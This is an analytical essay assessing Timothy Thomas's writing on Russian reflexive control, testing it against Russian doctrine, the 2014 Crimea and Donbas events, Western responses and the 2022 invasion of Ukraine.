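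In 2011 the Defense Ministry defined information war as conflict between two or more states in information space, intended to damage information systems and critically important structures, undermine political, economic and social systems, and destabilize society and government through mass psychological campaigns. Thomas equates the definition's final clause, "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents," with reflexive control.

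Thomas compares the ministry's clause with a 1974 definition by K. V. Tarakonov, in which one side gives the enemy reasons from which he "can logically infer his own decision", which the first side has determined in advance. The word "forcing" in the clause is consistent with reflexive control, since several Russian definitions of the term also use it. But Tarakonov describes a method, while the clause describes only a result. If a state shut down another country's power grid until that country's government signed a treaty, it would satisfy the clause without giving anyone false or selective grounds for a decision. Reflexive control is one way to do what the clause describes, so Thomas overstates the match when he finds "no difference".

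The ministry may also have been defining what other states do rather than what Russia does. Giles notes that most Russian texts on information warfare are presented as descriptions of what foreign powers do to Russia. The 2011 document is about awareness of threats and protecting the armed forces, and does not mention offensive activity. Officers who study an attack in order to resist it may well learn to carry it out, and Giles believes Russia has adopted some of what it takes to be Western practice. Still, the clause shows only that the ministry thought information war could force a government into a decision, not that it had adopted Lefebvre's method.

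The 2018 volumes of military definitions may reflect the wording of reflexive control's enthusiasts more than wider adoption of the concept. Their entries on reflexive control date from 2011 to 2014, and the 2011 entry on the "reflexive approach" closely follows an article that S. A. Nesterov and V. V. Stepanov wrote that year about how warships fight off air attacks.

### Doctrine as a stimulus

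Major General A. F. Klimenko wrote in *Military Thought* in 1997 that military doctrine has a reflexive function as well as a normative one. It guides Russian officers in using force, and it also influences the competing side that reads it. Ionov had listed "publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine" among his methods two years earlier, and the American analyst Clifford Reid had found the same device in Soviet sources in the 1980s. Thomas remarks that very few American analysts have considered that Russia might publish its doctrine as an act of reflexive control.

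If Klimenko was right, some of the material Thomas used for *Kremlin Kontrol* may be bait. The Soviet authorities had used an open source this way before. Thomas describes how they paraded fake intercontinental missiles in front of foreign attachés, who had few other legal ways to gather military information. They also prepared supporting disinformation for the intelligence services that would investigate. One aim was to get Western scientists to pursue technology that didn't exist. *Military Thought* is also known to have foreign readers, since it appears in an English edition.

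Falsifying doctrine, however, risks misleading Russia's own officers first, because they train by it. True doctrine can also influence foreigners. An accurate statement of when Russia would use nuclear weapons, for example, might deter them very well. A false journal article would be easier to plant because nobody has to follow it. But the journals contain decades of articles in which officers cite one another and sometimes disagree, and a planner would have trouble keeping so large a fiction consistent.

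Klimenko also published his claim openly, so the same suspicion applies to it. A few pages in a journal could lead foreign analysts to doubt every Russian doctrine they read afterwards. Some Russians have had a similar worry about the United States. They consider the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, a classic case of American reflexive control that helped exhaust the Soviet economy. They have wondered whether American talk of information warfare was a second attempt to make Russia overspend.

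An analyst in this position is like the defender who suspects planted information. The suspicion makes what he reads less reliable, but it doesn't tell him that the opposite is true. He needs evidence that would be hard to fake, such as training programs, procurement or actual operations. Tarakonov's 1974 definition and a dictionary entry dated 2013 describe reflexive control in nearly the same terms, and a deception is unlikely to have lasted four decades and outlived the state that began it. Claims about what Russian forces can do, or what they would do first in a war, deserve much less trust, because a planner would most want to mislead foreign readers about those things.

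## Crimea, Ukraine and the book's reception

Ukraine was Thomas's main test case in the years around *Kremlin Kontrol*. It provided evidence from operations, which are harder to fake than articles. The crisis there began in November 2013, when President Viktor Yanukovych, under pressure from Moscow, dropped a planned trade agreement with the European Union, and protesters occupied the Maidan, Kyiv's central square. On February 20, 2014, gunfire killed dozens of them. Yanukovych signed a peace deal with the opposition the next day, riot police left the government buildings 45 minutes later, and he fled the capital.

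Masked soldiers without insignia then appeared in Crimea, where Russia already had a naval base. Gunmen oversaw a closed session of the regional parliament that made Sergey Aksyonov, the leader of a pro-Russian party, prime minister. Meanwhile, Russian troops surrounded Ukrainian garrisons. After a hasty referendum in March, officials reported that 97% had voted to leave Ukraine, though nearly 40% of the population was not Russian. Russia annexed the peninsula two days later, although it had promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders.

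In April armed separatists seized buildings across the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. By July the Ukrainian army was winning ground back. That month a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing all 298 people aboard. In August Russia sent in its own troops and armor and reversed the course of the fighting. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in Minsk on September 5, but it broke down within months, and the separatists took the rail junction of Debaltseve in February 2015, just as a second ceasefire was supposed to begin.

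### Thomas's reading of 2014

Thomas gave these events a chapter in the Foreign Military Studies Office's 2015 book. In his account, Russian leaders saw the Maidan as an American-sponsored coup, another color revolution on their border, and responded with force, concealment and propaganda. He thinks they were wrong about the coup, citing a New York Times investigation that found Yanukovych's own allies had abandoned him and Western officials were as surprised as anyone. He also cites fact-checkers on the Russian claim that Washington had spent $5 billion on regime change. They found that the sum was American spending in Ukraine since 1992, including money for economic growth and humanitarian relief.

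Thomas adds his own argument that a country with a tired army and a shrinking budget would be unlikely to start a coup. This would not persuade Russian officers, who complain that color revolutions are cheap and need no army.

Russian soldiers in Crimea took the patches off their uniforms, so local reporters could not be sure who they were. Putin denied sending them before eventually admitting it. In the Donbas, local separatists similarly helped him deny Russian involvement. Thomas explains that this worried the Baltic states because trouble stirred up by local surrogates might not trigger Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defense.

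Thomas analyzes the propaganda using a checklist from Vladimir Ryzhkov, a former member of the Russian parliament, who got it from a KGB officer with experience in Afghanistan in the 1980s. According to the checklist, the state should convince its own public that the enemy caused the crisis, invent persecutions, demonize the other side, call its own aggression humanitarian and silence anyone who disagrees. Thomas finds a Russian example from 2014 for each item. In Crimea, for instance, the new authorities stopped the broadcasts of Black Sea TV, which supported the government in Kyiv. But most governments at war do several of these things, so the match is weaker evidence of a Soviet inheritance than it looks.

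Thomas (2015), in *Russia's 21st Century Information War*, says the campaign aimed to persuade people at home and abroad that Russia's territorial claims were legitimate responses to world events. In the 2015 book, he judges that the Kremlin gained control of information at home, where most Russians got their news from television, but found this harder abroad.

Thomas is less clear about whether Moscow was reacting to the Maidan or carrying out a plan. He reports the view of Andrei Illarionov, a former adviser to Putin, that Russia had considered annexing Crimea during Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 and again in 2010, when it looked as if Yulia Tymoshenko might win the presidency. But Thomas finds it hard to imagine that the strategy was more than a potential scenario before Yanukovych fled. Moscow could have been doing both if planners had a scheme ready and Putin saw his chance. Illarionov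 is only one witness, and by then a hostile one. If he is right, though, the fear of color revolutions can't be the whole explanation, because in 2010 the danger was an election. In 2004, 2010 and 2014, Moscow risked losing influence over Kyiv, which fits Thomas's theme of control better than his emphasis on street protest.

### Did Russia steer NATO?

Thomas suspected reflexive control in several episodes of the conflict. His boldest suggestion concerned NATO, which sent forces to its eastern members after the annexation. Russia then cited the buildup to justify a new military doctrine and higher defense spending. In his 2015 book, Thomas asked whether NATO had "unintentionally achieved a goal of Russia's choosing" by recreating the threat of the Cold War.

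NATO would almost certainly have sent the troops anyway. Its Baltic and East European members wanted protection from a neighbor that had just annexed part of another country, and Thomas himself writes that the alliance had little choice. A planner could still have exploited that predictable response, so the case depends on whether someone in Moscow wanted NATO troops closer to Russia.

The evidence for that is poor. Putin had warned NATO away from Ukraine at its Bucharest summit in 2008, and Thomas says the alliance's approach to Russia's borders may be the main reason for Putin's hostility to the West. Elsewhere in the book, he lists NATO's increased activity among the "unintended consequences" of Russia's actions in Ukraine, which contradicts the idea that Russia meant to provoke it. He seems uneasy about the idea too, since he adds that a Westerner would doubt it. The Russian armed forces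 did gain a good argument for a larger budget, but they could have benefited from NATO's response without Russia having arranged it.

Thomas's other evidence of intent comes from the journals. V. L. Makhnin's article about strangling an enemy in a "friendly" embrace appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, months before the Maidan protests began, but Thomas's 2019 paper mistakenly presents it as a comment on the conflict in Ukraine. Thomas then asks whether Putin did this to President Petro Poroshenko by meeting him about a truce just before a Russian invasion. The 2015 book had said only that Makhnin's ideas could apply to Ukraine, which is fair. An officer who had read Makhnin might try such an embrace, but Thomas offers no evidence that anyone planning Putin's diplomacy had read him.

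### Western restraint

Maria Snegovaya's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* (Institute for the Study of War, September 2015) makes the larger claim that Moscow had used reflexive control to persuade the United States and its European allies "to remain largely passive" while Russia tried to dismantle Ukraine. Together with Thomas's suggestion about NATO, this claim shows a problem with the concept, which can be used to explain opposite Western responses. Inaction can be attributed to Russia lulling the West, and troop deployments to Russia provoking it. Both explanations could be true, since Western governments made separate decisions about Ukraine and the Baltic states, but each needs its own evidence.

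Western governments had many reasons for restraint unrelated to Russian messages. Ukraine was not a member of NATO. Thomas adds in his 2015 chapter that six European countries got all their gas from Russia, and that European banks, energy companies and law firms were lobbying against tougher sanctions. The United States wanted Russian cooperation in nuclear talks with Iran and in supplying its troops in Afghanistan, and a decade of deployments had worn out its armed forces. Russian planners could rely on these constraints without deceiving anyone. The West also imposed several rounds of sanctions, so "passive" overstates its restraint.

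Local military advantage explains much of Russia's success in Crimea. Ukraine had let its army decay since the Soviet collapse, and most of its units were in the west of the country with old equipment and little training. The garrisons in Crimea didn't resist, and the new leaders in Kyiv were still sorting out what had happened. Russia had taken control before a Western government could have decided to help. In the Donbas, where Ukraine did fight and Russia had lost the advantage of surprise, similar methods led to a long war but did not create Novorossiya, the "New Russia" that Putin had hoped for. Snegovaya acknowledges much of this, conceding that Moscow hadn't fundamentally changed popular or elite attitudes, that it had won no major and sustainable successes on the ground, and that its strategy relied partly on surprise.

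Kofman (2017), in *A Comparative Guide to Russia's Use of Force*, emphasizes that Moscow rationed violence, "doling out force in prescribed doses" to gain political leverage. The August 2014 intervention fits this description, since Russia sent enough troops to save the separatists and bring Ukraine to negotiations, but far too few to conquer the country. A limited attack also gives foreign governments less reason to respond, and they can judge its size for themselves.

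Concealment may still have helped by giving reluctant leaders an excuse to wait. A NATO Defense College paper combines the two explanations, crediting Moscow with a "disguised blitzkrieg impact" that draws on elite troops as well as reflexive control. Snegovaya's summary doesn't identify a Western government that was ready to act but held back because it believed a Russian denial. Such a case would be needed to show that the disguise mattered more than the troops.

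### Reviews, reprints and a later rival

No substantial review of *Kremlin Kontrol* seems to have appeared. The clearest citation is by Thomas himself, who refers readers to it for reflexive control. The book is a government document available online through library catalogs, and 4th Watch Publishing sells a paperback reprint. The retailer's blurb for the book evidently describes a different publication, a study of Russian private military companies by the Army's Asymmetric Warfare Group.

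A 2022 audiobook of Thomas's text has the same blurb and lists that group as the copyright holder. One listener's March 2023 review, which discusses only the political half of the book, praised the research on how Putin had chosen subordinates and changed laws to secure his power. The listener gave up halfway, frustrated by the narrator's pronunciation of Russian and by facts and statistics that were hard to follow by ear, and planned to read the print version instead.

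Like *Kremlin Kontrol*, Oscar Jonsson's *The Russian Understanding of War* (2019) centers on information warfare and color revolutions. Jonsson asks whether Russia's leaders have changed their minds about what war is. He traces the question from Soviet thought through post-Soviet doctrine and security strategies, and concludes that they now consider nonmilitary means effective enough to blur the line between war and peace. His argument is easier to test than Thomas's because his question is narrower. A reader can check whether later Russian documents still treat armed violence as the defining feature of war, while "control" could describe almost any policy of an authoritarian state.

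Jonsson and Thomas also suggest different motives for 2014. In Jonsson's account, officials who believed the West was behind the Maidan could believe that it had already attacked, which would make the seizure of Crimea a counterattack. Thomas thinks they were trying to regain control of a situation they were losing. If Illarionov is right about 2010, Thomas's version explains more of the record, because a friendly president losing an election is hard to describe as an act of war.

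### What the 2022 invasion showed

In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions with fewer than 200,000 troops. Readers of Russian military journals had reason to expect something different, because contributors write about carefully calculating the relative strength of the two sides and weakening a victim from within before the decisive blow. Many Western analysts were surprised by how thinly the Russian army had spread its forces and how badly it coordinated them. Eighteen months into the war, the guest editor of the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (2023) wrote that the Kremlin had yet to achieve any of its objectives.

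Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues reconstructed the opening months of the war for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022). They found that Russia planned to overrun the country in ten days and used deception to keep Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv. The deception largely worked, and Russian troops north of the capital outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

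This is a better candidate for reflexive control than anything Thomas found in 2014. Russia wanted Ukraine to keep its forces elsewhere, and Ukraine did, though after eight years of fighting in the Donbas it might have left many of its best brigades there anyway. Russia still lost the battle for Kyiv, partly because its planners had also kept the plan secret from their own units, so the troops went in unprepared. The effort to control the enemy interfered with controlling Russia's own troops, two tasks that Kazakov and Kirishin had wanted to combine.

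Thomas had already noticed in the 2015 book that Russia didn't follow its own doctrine. He compared the military doctrine of December 2014 with events in Ukraine. The doctrine allows force only after political, diplomatic and other nonviolent means have failed, but Russian troops had entered Crimea without any negotiation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the doctrine appeared nine months after the annexation, but it was still a good warning.

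Theory and conduct differ partly because officers write the theory, but Putin decides when to fight and, as the wartime dismissals showed, who commands. CNA also found that a growing group of pro-war "war correspondents" damaged the high command's standing among many of the regime's own supporters. Such criticism of the military by loyalists fits poorly with Thomas's picture of a state that keeps information under control.

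A defender of Thomas's method would reply that theory is a guide to leaders' fears and aims rather than to how their army will perform, and that leaders act on these even when the army isn't ready. Much of this is right, and a reader of Thomas's 2015 chapter would not have thought that Moscow had accepted the loss of Ukraine. But Russian leaders had much the same fears and aims in 2016 and 2019, when they did not try to take Kyiv, so these can't explain the timing or scale of the 2022 invasion.

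Thomas made his best forecast by counting fighters, air defense systems, submarines and coastal troops, with little use of theory. In 2015 he warned that Russia was turning Crimea into a bridgehead from which it could move on Mariupol, Odesa or Transnistria, the breakaway strip of Moldova. Russian forces did advance out of Crimea in 2022, though they never reached Odesa. The 810th Naval Infantry Brigade, one of the units he had listed, fought in Mariupol.

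More recent research on Russian influence uses the newer term "cognitive warfare", which the Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* (2025) defines as influencing an opponent's reasoning, decisions and actions to win with less fighting or none. The concept is close to reflexive control but doesn't require the opponent to make one particular decision, so claims about it are even harder to refute.

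The institute's later work is more concrete. Its 2026 reports, published under the heading *Kremlin Goals and Politics*, include surveys of Russian cooperation agreements with foreign media outlets and of the journalism training that Russian state media offer in different countries. One report argues that the Kremlin is cultivating a global group of media workers trained in artificial intelligence. Researchers can count the agreements and courses, but to measure how much influence Moscow gains from them, they would have to follow the trainees' later reporting and its audiences.
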